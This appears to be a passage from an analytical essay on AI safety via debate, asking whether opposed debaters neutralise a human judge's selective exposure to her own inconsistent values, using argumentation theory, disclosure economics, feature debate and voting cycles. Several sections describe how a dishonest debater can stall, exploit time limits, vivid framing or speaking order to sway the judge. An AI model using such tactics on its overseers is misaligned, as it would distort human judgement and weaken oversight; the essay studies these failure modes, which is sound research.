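For example, any case for Y from her commitments must use P1, which her decision about the miner contradicts, and any case for X must use P2, which her decision about the patient contradicts. Adding reasons does not help, because the flawed premise is still there. If a contradiction with something else she believes counts as a flaw, each debater can always beat the other's case. The rule then doesn't determine who should win, and the verdict may depend on something as arbitrary as who speaks last.

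If the judge were told to count only false statements and bad reasoning as flaws, neither reminder would win the debate automatically. But she would still hear about the patient or the miner and might well change her mind, so selective exposure would still affect the outcome through her own weighing instead of through the rule.

### Mutual attack and the burden of proof

Researchers in argumentation theory have studied standoffs like this for decades. Dung ignored what arguments are about and looked only at which ones attack which. In his strictest standard, the grounded extension, one first accepts every argument that nothing attacks. One then accepts any argument if accepted arguments attack all of its attackers, and repeats this step until there is nothing new to accept.

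Dung's example of a standoff is Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. As a Quaker he was presumably a pacifist, and as a Republican he presumably was not. Each argument attacks the other, so the strictest standard, which has to start from an unattacked argument, accepts neither. Dung also defines a more permissive standard, the preferred extension. This is a set of arguments that do not attack one another and that together answer every attack from outside, and it cannot be enlarged without breaking one of those conditions. This standard allows two positions on Nixon, one for each argument.

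The arguments "save the greater number, so fund Y" and "never abandon an identified person, so fund X" stand in the same relation. If each conflict between the judge's commitments counts as an attack in both directions, her commitments have three preferred extensions, which are the same as the three maximal consistent subsets, and only U passes the strictest standard.

A debater would rather have an attack that goes in one direction. Suppose the judge always lets a decision about a real case overrule a principle, and never the reverse. Her two principles still attack each other. What survives the strictest standard then depends on which cases the debaters mention:

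| Cases mentioned | Commitments that survive | Project they support |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | U | X or Y, undecided |
| The patient only | U, C1, P1 | Y |
| The miner only | U, C2, P2 | X |
| Both | U, C1, C2 | X or Y, undecided |

When she hears only about the patient, nothing attacks C1, so C1 defeats P2. P2 was the only thing attacking P1, so P1 survives and she funds Y. Hearing only about the miner leads her to X in the same way. When she hears about both, she no longer has a clear answer. The opponent has corrected the one-sided exposure in that she no longer funds Y merely because nobody mentioned the miner, but she still has to fund something.

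Courts often have to decide cases in a similar position, and they use a burden of proof to do it. Prakken and Sartor, in *A Logical Analysis of Burdens of Proof*, connect this practice to Dung's kind of theory. They call an argument justified if it survives all its conflicts, overruled if a justified argument attacks it, and defensible if it is in a conflict that can't be resolved. The side with the burden of persuasion needs a justified argument, not just a defensible one. For example, someone who sues over a contract must prove that there was an offer and that the defendant accepted it. If the defendant says she was insane when she accepted, she must prove that, so the contract stands if the evidence about her sanity is evenly balanced. *Burden of Persuasion in Argumentation* (2020) builds the same principle into formal rules for accepting and rejecting arguments. When it is uncertain which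 of two opposed arguments is better, the one with the burden loses.

A debate could break the tie between X and Y by giving one side the burden of proof. If X's debater has to prove that the child should get the money, Y wins the standoff, and vice versa. Sometimes there is a decent reason to put the burden on a particular side, such as one option being irreversible. But the judge's conflicting commitments don't provide a reason here, so whoever writes the rules of the debate would be choosing the project.

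The standard of proof also matters. Prakken and Sartor explain that on the balance of probabilities, an argument only slightly stronger than its rival can defeat it outright, but to win beyond reasonable doubt, it must be much stronger. A judge who is only slightly surer about the patient than about the miner could have a clear answer under the lower standard and a standoff under the higher one. A high standard prevents tiny differences from deciding the verdict, but it leaves more questions open. Prakken and Sartor say that logic cannot provide the standards for comparing arguments.

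A debate could also put the burden on both debaters and let them say that the question is open. Irving and colleagues wanted judges to reward a debater for admitting ignorance if it could successfully argue that the ignorance was justified. In their holiday example, Alice could say that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare. To beat this, Bob would have to name an advantage of Bali that isn't offset by an advantage of Alaska the judge finds incomparable to it. They also warned that debate would be useless if the best strategy were to argue that nobody can know anything for certain. This worry is more serious for values than for facts. A judge with many inconsistencies may have few determinate answers beyond obvious ones like rejecting the renovation. "Your values leave this open" would then be true but would not much help a judge who has to decide how to spend the money.

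### Ranking the commitments

So far all of the judge's commitments have counted equally, but one could reasonably object that real commitments don't. She might be far surer that she should save the greater number than that one hurried rescue was right. If so, the reminder about the miner is true but shouldn't change her mind. She should conclude that the rescue was a mistake.

Ranking commitments is a standard way to handle inconsistency in AI systems that reason with logic. Benferhat, Cayrol and colleagues, in *Inconsistency management and prioritized syntax-based entailment*, study methods that use such priorities, including one that ranks the maximal consistent subsets themselves. If the judge ranks her commitments without ties, she can go down the list and keep each one unless it contradicts what she has already kept.

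Suppose she ranks her commitments C1, P1, C2, P2. She keeps the patient case (C1) and the principle of saving the greater number (P1), drops the miner case (C2) because it contradicts that principle, drops P2, and funds Y. There are 24 ways to rank these four commitments. Nine lead her to fund Y, nine lead her to fund X, and six leave her with the two cases and no principle. She keeps U wherever she ranks it.

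She often doesn't need a complete ranking. If she is surer of P1 than of P2 and the miner, the answer is Y wherever she ranks the patient. Ranking also makes one of the four replies easier to check. When a debater asks her to give up P1 because of the miner, she can see from her ranking that she should give up the miner instead. Ranking therefore makes the problem much smaller for a judge who knows her priorities. For a judge who doesn't, the even split between X and Y means the ranking decides the verdict, so the debaters will presumably try to influence it, perhaps with more true reminders.

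In *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks*, the computer scientist Bench-Capon ranks the values behind arguments instead. An argument defeats one it attacks unless the audience ranks the attacked argument's value higher. Each ranking leads to exactly one position if no loop of attacks stays within a single value, but loops that do remain dilemmas. This is a problem for the judge because both of her principles are about saving lives, so ranking life above money would not help her choose between them. She would need to split the value, perhaps into saving more people and loyalty to a particular person.

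Bench-Capon's example involves a diabetic, Hal, who loses his insulin by accident and takes some from Carla's house while she is out. One argument is that people may use others' property to save their own lives. Another is that someone who infringes property rights should pay compensation, and a third is that nobody should die because they are too poor to pay. But Carla is diabetic too, so taking her insulin endangers her life. In the full set of six arguments, Hal may take the insulin only if he replaces it, whether one ranks life or property higher. This is encouraging because two people who disagree about values can still be bound to accept the same conclusion.

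But this depends on the danger to Carla. Bench-Capon considers a version in which she is a pharmacist who does not need insulin herself. Without the argument about her life, the ranking matters again, and someone who puts life above property would let Hal take the insulin without compensating her. The same would happen in a debate about the original case if neither debater mentioned that Carla was diabetic. A judge with a firm and sensible ranking would then reach the wrong conclusion by her own standards.

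## When opposed debaters bring out everything that matters

In the story of Hal and Carla, though, a debater arguing that Hal must replace the insulin would have every reason to mention that Carla is diabetic. The judge goes wrong only if that debater misses the fact or runs out of time. Similarly, if Y's debater reminds the judge of the patient but leaves out the miner, X's debater can mention the miner.

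Economists have studied this incentive since the 1980s, usually in trials, sales or lobbying, where interested parties can hide evidence but cannot fake it. Reminders about the judge's own values are much like such evidence, since she would probably notice a made-up one. The economics of disclosure therefore provides the best argument that opposed debaters cancel out selective exposure.

### Why hiding something fails against an opponent

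*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines the conventional wisdom that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. It finds that a sophisticated and well-informed decision-maker may not need competition. For example, someone buying a used car can assume that a service record the seller doesn't show is as bad as a record could be. Any seller with a better record than that then gains by showing it. But the buyer has to know what records could exist and what the seller wants.

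A judge can't easily be suspicious in this way about her own values, because if she knew which tensions a debater might be hiding, she would hardly need the debater to point them out. People also seem to be bad at allowing for evidence they don't see. In *Endogenous sample selection and partial naiveté*, Esponda and Vespa (2015) describe an experiment in which subjects could easily correct for a biased sample if they understood that it was biased, but essentially none of them did so optimally.

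Milgrom and Roberts's result on less sophisticated decision-makers is the one that matters for debate. They found that competition is not generally enough for these decision-makers, but that it can reduce or even eliminate their need for suspicion and prior knowledge if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Debate is zero-sum, so the debaters' interests are completely opposed.

The reasoning is short when there are only two possible verdicts. As before, v(S) is the judge's verdict on the tensions the debaters raise, and v(T) is her verdict on all the tensions, raised or not.

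1. Suppose the debate ends with v(S) ≠ v(T).
2. The debater who lost would then have won if the judge had considered all of T.
3. That debater could have raised every tension that was still missing.
4. So it did not play as well as it could have.

So if both debaters play as well as possible, v(S) = v(T), which is neutralization. This holds even if the judge never wonders why she is hearing about the patient and not the miner, and even if the question has no correct answer. Nobody can refute a true reminder, but the losing debater only has to raise others. The argument assumes that both debaters know all of T, that either has time to raise all of it, and that the judge's verdict depends only on which tensions she has heard.

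The debaters may not have to prove everything they say. In *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, Lipman and Seppi (1995) studied informed speakers who send messages in turn to an uninformed decision-maker and can prove only some of their claims. They asked when she could follow a rule that always leads her to the full truth, even if she knows very little about the speakers' preferences or strategies. If she knows only that the speakers want different decisions, little proof is needed, because one of them will always want to correct a mistaken inference. Their earlier working paper, *Partial Provability in Communication Games*, gives political debates and trials as examples of such situations.

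In a debate about values, Y's debater might say that the judge has never knowingly saved one person rather than several. Proving this would mean going through her whole life, but X's debater can disprove it just by mentioning the miner. If X's debater stays silent, the judge has some reason to believe the claim, provided X's debater would have known about the miner.

### A jury that takes the evidence at face value

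The most encouraging result for a naive judge comes from *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian* (Froeb and Kobayashi, 1996), which models a civil trial where each side pays to produce statistical evidence and then shows the jury only part of it. The jury starts with a bias and treats what it sees as a random sample. It still reaches the decision it would have reached with full information, as long as both sides choose to produce evidence.

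Two biased selections can add up to a fair one. Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time, and a jury has to estimate that figure. Each side tosses the coin 100 times. One side shows only its heads, about 70 of them, and the other shows only its tails, about 30. A jury that pools these tosses without correcting for this selection sees about 70 heads in 100, which is correct. The estimate works because heads came up more often, so the side showing heads had more to show.

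The same could happen with a judge's past decisions. If she has usually chosen to save the greater number, a debater looking for such decisions will find more than an opponent looking for exceptions. But this only works if both debaters can show everything they find. If each could mention only 20 decisions, the judge would see 20 on each side and conclude that her record was evenly split.

### Debaters who have to look for the evidence

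These debaters already have evidence or are willing to spend resources to get it. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017), in *Competition in Persuasion*, studied parties who start with no private information and choose what information to provide. They found that competition can increase or reduce the amount of information revealed. They also identified the condition under which competition never produces less information than collusion would, whatever the parties want. Their companion paper, *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (2016), analyzes a setting that meets this condition, where each party can add any information to what the others provide but cannot remove any.

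Even so, exactly opposed interests do not guarantee that the debaters will reveal everything that matters, because what they reveal also depends on how their reward varies with the judge's belief. Suppose the judge is 60% confident that her values favour Y, and going through her past decisions would settle the matter, but neither debater knows what those decisions show. If the judge simply picks a winner, X's debater will go through the decisions, because it has a 40% chance of winning if someone does and will lose if no one does.

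Suppose developers instead give each debater points equal to the judge's final confidence in its side. X's debater gets 40 points if nobody looks. If it looks, it has a 40% chance of getting 100 points and otherwise gets nothing, so it still averages 40. Neither debater therefore has a reason to look. Gentzkow and Kamenica found that when two opposed parties have payoffs like these, any amount of disclosure can be an equilibrium, including none. If the payoffs are nonlinear in the right way, as they are when the judge picks a winner, full disclosure is the only equilibrium in which nobody randomizes. This is one reason to have the judge pick a winner.

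In practice, competition seems to help without bringing out everything. In a laboratory experiment, Wu and Ye (2021, also titled *Competition in Persuasion*) compared one sender with two competing senders who revealed information in turn. The two senders together revealed more than the single sender, and the receiver earned more, but they did not reveal everything, as theory predicted they would.

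### When time runs out

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, applied similar reasoning to AI debate and added a limit on the debate's length. In their model, called feature debate, the world is a long list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1. The question is about a quantity that depends on some of those features. Both debaters can see the whole list. Each gives an answer, and then they take turns revealing one feature at a time for N rounds.

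A debater cannot lie about a feature, because the opponent would point out the lie and the judge could check it. At the end, the judge works out the expected answer given the features she has seen, and the debater whose answer is closer to it wins. She is as naive as the jury, because she ignores that the debaters chose which features to show her.

Debate reaches the correct answer when that answer depends on N features or fewer, because either debater could reveal all of them alone. But when it depends on N + 1 features, the error can be as high as 1, the largest possible value, and for some questions it averages ½.

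One cause is that some answers take longer to defend. If the question is whether ten features all equal 1, and they do, the honest debater has to reveal all ten, while its opponent only has to avoid helping. An argument about values can be at the same disadvantage if it makes sense only after the judge has seen several of her commitments together, while the opposing argument needs only one.

An opponent can also stall. In the model, the dishonest debater reveals an unlikely problem that looks fatal until the honest one spends a turn revealing an equally unlikely fix. With enough such problems, the dishonest debater can use up the honest one's time. Y's debater could do something similar by bringing up the patient even though it knows from the hospital's records that the treatment had already stopped working. X's debater would then have to use the turn it had wanted for the miner to bring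 up those records.

Kovařík and Carey got better results for questions where each feature is independent evidence about the answer. They suggest that the pros and cons of a car are roughly like this. Each piece of evidence then has a fixed weight, and the judge can simply add the weights up:

final belief = starting belief + weight shown for X − weight shown for Y.

Beliefs here are log-odds, the logarithm of the probability that X is right divided by the probability that it is wrong. Who speaks first makes no difference, and with N turns each debater should show its N strongest pieces of evidence. The size of the error is then the difference between the weight of the evidence X's debater leaves out and the weight of the evidence Y's debater leaves out, so there is no error when the two weights are equal, even if both are large.

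### Five tensions

For example, a judge with no initial leaning might have five tensions in its values that bear on the choice between X and Y. Three favour X, with weights 5, 2 and 2, and two favour Y, with weights 4 and 4. Each debater raises the strongest tension on its side first.

| Tensions raised | Weight for X | Weight for Y | Verdict | Left unshown for X and Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One by each side | 5 | 4 | X by 1 | 4 and 4 |
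| Two by each side | 7 | 8 | Y by 1 | 2 and 0 |
| All five | 9 | 8 | X by 1 | 0 and 0 |

The judge would fund X after weighing everything. A debate in which each side gets one turn also leads her to X, but only because the hidden weights happen to be equal. She reaches the right verdict after hearing only two of her five tensions. Holland and colleagues found that a correct verdict does not determine which true claims the debaters showed.

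A second turn makes the result worse. Y's debater has now shown everything it has, but X's debater had no time to raise a tension of weight 2, so Y wins. The debaters have the same information, number of turns and skill, and neither has made a mistake. Adversarial symmetry holds perfectly, but neutralization still fails. Equal speaking time favours a side with a few strong points over a side with many weaker ones.

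The judge could sometimes notice that the debate has stopped too early, but only if she knows how many tensions there are. If the debaters raise their strongest tensions first, anything a side has left weighs no more than the last tension it raised. After two turns each, X's debater has just raised a tension worth 2 and Y's debater one worth 4. If the judge knows that there are five in all, she can work out that the missing one is worth at most 2 to X or at most 4 to Y. Y leads by only 1, so a tension worth 2 to X would reverse the verdict, and she should ask for another round.

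Unequal skill causes a different kind of error. Suppose Y's debater overlooks one of its two tensions. X then leads 5 to 4 after one turn each, 7 to 4 after two and 9 to 4 at the end. The judge funds X, as she would have after weighing everything, but a close decision now looks easy.

The oversight could also change the outcome. If she had started out leaning towards Y by 3, a full weighing would favour Y by 2, but after this debate she would favour X by 2. More time would not help, because Y's debater doesn't know about the missing tension and X's debater has no reason to mention it. Kovařík and Carey expected stronger debaters to win even from positions that favour a weaker opponent. They also thought a losing debater might complicate the debate to make the outcome more random, as people do in Go.

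### Do the assumptions hold for values?

Opposed debaters can cancel out selective exposure even when a tension has no equally strong one on the other side. If the judge had never approved of rescuing the miner, X's debater might have no answer to the reminder about the patient, and she would fund Y. But she would also fund Y after weighing everything, so the one-sided debate would not have distorted her decision.

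A tension needs to have the same weight in the debate as it would in a full weighing. Some tensions are easier to describe movingly than others. If a vivid account of the patient's case made one of Y's 4s feel like a 6, Y would win 10 to 9 even though nothing was hidden. X's debater could try to describe its own tensions just as vividly, but they might offer less to work with. Experiments would be needed to find out whether a rival framing would undo the effect.

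A more serious problem is that the debaters may be unable to find the tensions. In the simplest disclosure models, they know everything relevant, but the judge's past decisions may be recorded only in her memory. Kovařík and Carey considered extending their model to debaters with imperfect information, and thought this extension especially relevant to questions about human preferences. A debater that guesses at the judge's past also loses the advantage of verifiable evidence if she no longer remembers what she thought.

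Using two copies of the same model does not solve this, because they will probably have many of the same blind spots. If both copies overlook one of the tensions worth 2 that favour X, Y wins 8 to 7 however long the debate lasts. Neither debater has an advantage, yet the judge funds the wrong project by her own values. A different model might have found the missing tension, but using one could make the debaters less equal.

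Having enough time is hard to guarantee when nobody knows how many tensions there are. It helps if a few of them matter much more than the rest. Kovařík and Carey analyzed a version of their model where each turn reveals one binary digit of a feature, and each feature matters at most half as much as the one before. The error after N rounds is at most

L / 2^⌊√N⌋,

where L is the most that the answer can vary and ⌊√N⌋ is the square root of N, rounded down. After 9 rounds the error is at most an eighth of L, and after 25 rounds at most a thirty-second. This is reassuring for questions that ask for an estimate. It is less so when the judge must choose between two projects, because a small error can reverse a decision as close as 9 to 8.

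Longer debates also demand more of the judge's attention. Gentzkow and Kamenica assume that she can process everything without effort, so no party can drown out another with useless messages. Their main results depend on this assumption. Real judges get tired, and length alone can sway them, as it did in Google DeepMind's mathematics experiments.

More arguments can even do harm if some of them are bad. In *Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate*, Handfield, Garcia and colleagues (2025) simulated discussions between two people who want true beliefs but dislike changing their minds, with no judge and no prize for winning. Further arguments brought them closer to the truth when every argument was valid, but could take them away from it when they sometimes accepted invalid ones. A judge might have the same problem if she wrongly accepts that two of her commitments conflict and drops one of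 them.

Adding the weights of tensions may not give the right total either. Suppose the two tensions of weight 2 that favour X are two occasions on which the judge protected an identified person for the same reason. Once she has considered the first, the second might add nothing new. X's total would then be 7 instead of 9, and Y should win 8 to 7. But a judge who counts each reminder separately would still choose X. The weight of a tension may also depend on when the judge hears about it.

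This is a smaller problem than it looks when there is enough time. The four-step argument doesn't rely on addition, only on the judge having some verdict after considering all of T. Similarly, feature debate reaches the right answer with enough rounds, however the features combine. Addition matters when time is short, because each debater can use it to decide what to leave out, and we can use it to work out how large the error could be.

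The judge's fixed scale seems the hardest assumption to defend. In the disclosure models, the parties change what the decision-maker knows but not what she wants. A car buyer who learns that the brakes are worn still cares about safety as much as before. But when the judge hears about the patient and gives up P2, her principle about identified people, she changes the standard she will apply to everything she hears next. If the debate changes how much each tension counts, her verdict no longer depends only on which tensions she has heard, and there may be no single v(T) for the losing debater to insist on.

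Debaters can try to change the scale without hiding anything, by offering rival interpretations of the same facts. In *Using Models to Persuade*, Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2021) model a persuader who proposes a way of interpreting facts that everyone can already see. The audience adopts whichever interpretation makes those facts look most likely, given its prior beliefs. A false interpretation can therefore beat the true one if it fits better, and disclosure can't prevent this because the audience already has all the facts.

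Fit does limit how far an interpretation can move someone. Let d be the facts and m an interpretation under which they have probability Pr(d | m). By Bayes' rule, for any conclusion ω,

Pr(ω | d, m) ≤ Pr(ω) / Pr(d | m).

If m makes the facts 50% likely, it can at most double the audience's confidence in any conclusion, and if m makes them certain, it can't increase that confidence at all. Competition over fit can therefore push the audience back towards what it believed before it saw the facts. This protects the audience from wild interpretations, but it also stops it from learning much from the facts.

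Something similar can happen with the judge's values, though they aren't a set of probabilities, when debaters offer her principles to explain her past decisions. X's debater might offer the principle with an exception for people in immediate danger, and Y's debater the one with an exception for people hurt doing dangerous work for others. Both principles fit her past decisions, but they imply different decisions about the child. If she recalls another decision that contradicts one of the principles, the debater who offered it can add an exception. With enough exceptions, either principle will fit every decision she has made, so the fit won't help her decide which project to fund.

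## When the order of speaking decides the result

Another premise of the four-step argument for neutralization was that there were only two possible verdicts. With three or more, the judge can clearly prefer one option in every pair and still have no favourite, because her preferences form a cycle. The winner may then depend on who speaks second.

### A holiday with no best destination

Irving and colleagues use the holiday debate to explain why a debate can achieve a lot with only two statements. Suppose the judge can rank any two destinations. If Alice names anything but the best one, Bob names a better one and wins. So Alice can win only by naming the best destination, and training should teach her to do that. The judge only has to compare the two places named, rather than consider every place in the world.

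For this to work, her comparisons also have to fit together into a single ranking. Suppose instead that she prefers

- Bali to Alaska, because it is warmer;
- Crete to Bali, because the flight is shorter;
- Alaska to Crete, because she has always wanted to see a glacier.

If Alice says Alaska, Bob says Bali. If she says Bali, he says Crete, and if she says Crete, he says Alaska. Bob wins every time, without lying or knowing anything Alice doesn't. If Bob spoke first, Alice would win every time.

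Write x ≻ y for "the judge prefers x to y". A judge with a best destination satisfies

∃x ∀y ≠ x, x ≻ y,

meaning that some destination beats all the others. The judge with the circle satisfies

∀x ∃y, y ≻ x,

meaning that every destination loses to some other. Bob always has a winning answer, but it is a different answer each time. If he wins with Bali, all the judge can infer is that Alice said Alaska.

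The rest of the debate may not correct this. Under the original rules, a debater who switches to a new answer admits defeat, so Alice can't switch from Alaska to Crete after hearing Bali without losing. Irving and colleagues accept that this rule would be unnatural in a human discussion, but they are interested in debaters who already use the best arguments available. Without the rule, each new destination could beat the previous one, and whoever spoke last would win.

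### Why there is always a winner

In any debate with a limited number of statements, one debater can always win, as long as the debaters take turns, see everything, and cannot draw. The existence of a sure winner therefore doesn't show that the debate has found something out. Suppose Alice gives an answer and Bob replies. If Alice has an answer that beats every reply, she can always win. Otherwise, Bob can always win, because each of her possible answers has a reply that beats it. For longer debates, the same reasoning applies to the last statement, then to the one before it, and so on back to the start.

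This holds for any judge. If a judge always chose the destination that comes later in the alphabet, Alice could do very well by naming Zürich.

The result about PSPACE doesn't contradict this. It applies to questions that have a correct answer, with the judging procedure H chosen so that Alice can win exactly when the answer is yes. Developers who use a human judge can't choose how she judges. In a sense the debate still works, because if Bob can win whatever Alice says, then no destination beats all the others. But that doesn't answer the judge's question, which was where to go on holiday. She also sees only one debate, which doesn't show her that Bob could have beaten Alice's other answers too.

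Speaking second can help even when there is a correct answer. In the digit experiment with six pixels, the honest debater won 67.4% of the time when it moved first and 81.5% when it moved second. When the dishonest debater had to commit to a digit in advance, the honest debater won 87.4% and 90.4% of the time, so commitment reduced the gap from 14 points to 3. In the holiday debate, Bob also commits to an answer, but only after hearing Alice's. Alice and Bob would have to commit at the same time to remove his advantage.

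### Naming destinations at the same time

Suppose Alice and Bob each name a destination without seeing the other's choice. Real judges are not perfectly predictable, so say the judge chooses Bali over Alaska with probability 0.9, Crete over Bali with probability 0.7, and Alaska over Crete with probability 0.6. If both debaters name the same place, a fair coin decides who wins.

Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning*, analyze choices like this as a game in which a player's payoff is the probability of winning minus the probability of losing. Bali against Alaska, for example, earns 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Alice's payoffs are:

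| Alice names | Bob names Alaska | Bob names Bali | Bob names Crete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska | 0 | −0.8 | +0.2 |
| Bali | +0.8 | 0 | −0.4 |
| Crete | −0.2 | +0.4 | 0 |

If Bob always named the same destination, Alice would learn to name the one that beats it. So he has to be unpredictable. Let a, b and c be the probabilities that he names Alaska, Bali and Crete. The game is the same for both players and one's gain is the other's loss, so in equilibrium each earns zero on average. With this circle of preferences, Bob has to use all three destinations, in proportions that leave Alice with zero whichever one she names:

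- Alaska earns her −0.8b + 0.2c = 0, so c = 4b.
- Bali earns her 0.8a − 0.4c = 0, so c = 2a.
- Crete earns her −0.2a + 0.4b = 0, so a = 2b.

The three probabilities add up to 1, so 2b + b + 4b = 1, and Bob names Alaska 2/7 of the time, Bali 1/7 and Crete 4/7. Alice's expected payoff is then zero whichever destination she names: −0.8/7 + 0.8/7 for Alaska, 1.6/7 − 1.6/7 for Bali and −0.4/7 + 0.4/7 for Crete. She therefore has no reason to prefer any destination, and if she uses the same proportions, neither does Bob.

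Each debater now wins half the time, and the answer is random. If users take a trained debater's answer without running the debate, they get Alaska with probability 2/7, Bali with 1/7 and Crete with 4/7. Running the debate and taking the winner's answer gives the same probabilities, since each destination wins half the times a debater names it. If the judge asked twice, she would get different recommendations with probability 4/7.

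The symmetric game is fair to the debaters, but the verdict still depends on how they happen to play. Klimenko (2015), in *Intransitivity in Theory and in the Real World*, argues that someone with circular preferences may still be able to choose well with all three options in front of her, because her preferences between pairs don't determine that choice. If so, the judge can have a verdict for the debate to get wrong. He suggests ranking each option by its average margin against the whole set. Bali comes first by this standard, with margins that add up to +0.4, compared with +0.2 for Crete and −0.6 for Alaska, but the debate recommends Bali only one time in seven.

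She might reasonably use a different method, such as choosing the option whose worst defeat is smallest. That option is Crete, which loses to Alaska by only 0.2. But with any method that picks a single destination, a lottery over all three will often pick a different one, and neutralization fails.

Training may not reach the lottery. If both debaters start out saying Alaska, one will switch to Bali, the other will then switch to Crete, and Alaska will start winning again. Irving and colleagues knew of no theory that guarantees that self-play converges, though they noted that it had worked well in Go. If training kept cycling, the recommended destination would depend on when the developers stopped it.

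### When one answer beats all the others

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove a general condition for avoiding the lottery. They study a training method in which two language models compete to produce the response that people prefer. This resembles the opening of a simultaneous debate, without the arguments that follow. Assuming no two responses tie, there is an equilibrium in which each model always gives the same response if and only if one response beats every other in a pairwise comparison. That equilibrium is then the only one.

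Both debaters will keep saying x only if the judge prefers no other response to it, because otherwise either debater could gain by switching to the preferred response. Conversely, if x beats every other response, a debater who says anything else will lose more often than not to one who says x.

A cycle of preferences is therefore not always a problem. In one of their examples, three responses form a cycle, but majorities of 53%, 52% and 51% prefer a fourth response to each of them. Both models always give the fourth. Likewise, it wouldn't matter that the judge's preferences among Alaska, Bali and Crete form a cycle if she would rather go to Portugal than to any of them. The answer can still be fragile. If the 51% fell to 49%, no response would beat all the others and the lottery would return.

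Liu and colleagues consider the lottery a good thing because the preferences they study come from a population, and a model that varies its answers continues to represent people in the minority. Ma and colleagues also defend it, arguing that no other strategy beats it. These are decent arguments when many people with different tastes use the same model. They are much weaker when one judge has to make one decision, because all the preferences are hers and there is no minority to be fair to. If the options are medical projects, it is hard to see why she should let the debaters' randomizing decide whether a child gets treated.

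Liu and colleagues assume that each person has a consistent ranking, and remark that it would otherwise be impossible to align a model even with one individual. But their condition for a single answer uses only the probabilities of preferring one response to another, so it also applies to one inconsistent judge.

Cycles can also appear when every judge is consistent. Irving and colleagues suggest a majority vote of several judges as one possible remedy for biased judging. Suppose three judges rank the destinations as follows:

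| Judge | Favourite | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Crete | Bali | Alaska |
| Ben | Bali | Alaska | Crete |
| Clara | Alaska | Crete | Bali |

Two of the three judges prefer Bali to Alaska, two prefer Crete to Bali, and two prefer Alaska to Crete. The panel's majority preferences are therefore circular, even though no individual judge's are. This is the Condorcet paradox, and it means that adding judges could create the problem in a debate that didn't have it.

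### Controlling the agenda

Political scientists have studied what someone can do with a panel like this by choosing its agenda, meaning the order in which it votes on options. Suppose the panel votes between two destinations, drops the loser, and then votes between the winner and the remaining one:

| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska or Bali | Bali | Bali or Crete | Crete |
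| Bali or Crete | Crete | Crete or Alaska | Alaska |
| Alaska or Crete | Alaska | Alaska or Bali | Bali |

The destination that enters last always wins, so whoever sets the agenda can choose where everyone goes. A single judge whose preferences form the same circle could be steered just as easily.

McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, treated options as points in a space with two or more dimensions, such as the level of taxes and the level of defence spending, where each voter prefers points closer to their own ideal. There is almost never a point that beats all others by majority vote. Without one, a chain of majority votes can lead from any point to any other, so an agenda-setter who knows everyone's preferences can get whatever outcome they want. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities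 in Formal Voting Models*, extended the result to much more general preferences. The chain can end at an outcome that every voter likes less than some alternative.

Agendas also influence real decisions. Plott and Levine (1978), in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions*, took up the subject partly because they belonged to a large flying club that was about to choose its aircraft. The club had a few hundred possible fleets left to consider, and its members, who disagreed strongly, would decide by majority vote at a single meeting. Plott and Levine had their own preferences about the fleet and a chance to shape the agenda. An earlier version of the study, Levine and Plott (1975), *On Using the Agenda to Influence Group Decisions*, reports on this case and several series of experiments. They found that the way a group divides up its options strongly influences what it chooses,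 and that this influence is systematic enough to model mathematically.

Those experiments severely restricted conversation between committee members. *Communication and Agenda Influence* (1978) describes a follow-up designed to encourage discussion, in which the agenda was still a predominant factor in the outcome. This suggests that discussing the options with the debaters may not free a judge from the effects of order, though the experiments studied groups rather than one person's inconsistent values.

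Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, point out that McKelvey's agenda-setter has to know what every voter wants, and that the voters must vote sincerely at each step and be willing to switch for the tiniest improvement. If voters know the whole agenda in advance and vote strategically, the setter has much less power. Leading voters away from the centre of their preferences may also take an impractically long agenda, or one that jumps wildly back and forth.

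Some of these limits would protect a judge in a debate better than others. A short debate gives the debaters few steps to lead her somewhere extreme, but when preferences among three destinations form a circle, two choices are enough for the order to matter. She is also less protected because she is supposed to say sincerely which answer is better, and the debaters may know her preferences very well.

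Two debaters who answer at the same time protect the judge from options that are worse by every standard she has. Suppose two of her options are trips to Crete at the same price, one with a good hotel and one with a bad one, and she prefers the good hotel by every standard. A lone agenda-setter could conceivably steer her to the bad hotel. But neither of two competing debaters has a reason to name it, because the good hotel does at least as well against every other destination and beats the bad hotel directly. Competition doesn't, however, help her choose between options that are each better in some respect.

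### How often would one judge have a cycle?

This might matter little in practice if individual people rarely have circular preferences. There is little evidence either way. Klimenko says that researchers have repeatedly suggested that such preferences exist, and that the idea has both advocates and critics. He argues that they must be common because people commonly judge options by several criteria and don't notice or care about small differences. This is a good reason to expect some cycles, but it doesn't show how many there are.

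Liu and colleagues simulated populations of people ranking three options, varying at random the share who held each of the six possible rankings. About 6% of the populations had a cycle. Every simulated person was consistent, so this figure is not an estimate of how often one judge would have a cycle.

Klimenko's two causes could easily occur together in moral decisions. Suppose the judge's third project is W, which treats three patients on a hospital ward, instead of the renovation. She has heard about the ward but has never met the patients.

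| Project | Expected lives saved | What she knows about the people |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | She knows the child by name |
| W | 3 | She knows which ward they are on |
| Y | 5 | Nobody knows who they are |

Suppose she helps the people she knows more about, unless the other project would save at least three more lives. She then prefers W to Y, because Y would save only two more lives, and X to W for the same reason. But she prefers Y to X, because Y would save four more. Her preferences go in a circle, so for each project there is another she prefers. If the debaters answer in turn, whoever answers second can win.

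Having more options also makes it harder for one of them to beat all the others. In Liu and colleagues' model with three voters who rank options at random, the chance that such an option exists roughly halves each time the number of options quadruples. The same math would apply to a single judge who had three unrelated criteria and always preferred whichever option was better on at least two of them. Real criteria usually overlap, so this probably exaggerates the problem. But debaters who can give any answer, as in the holiday debate, have thousands of options.

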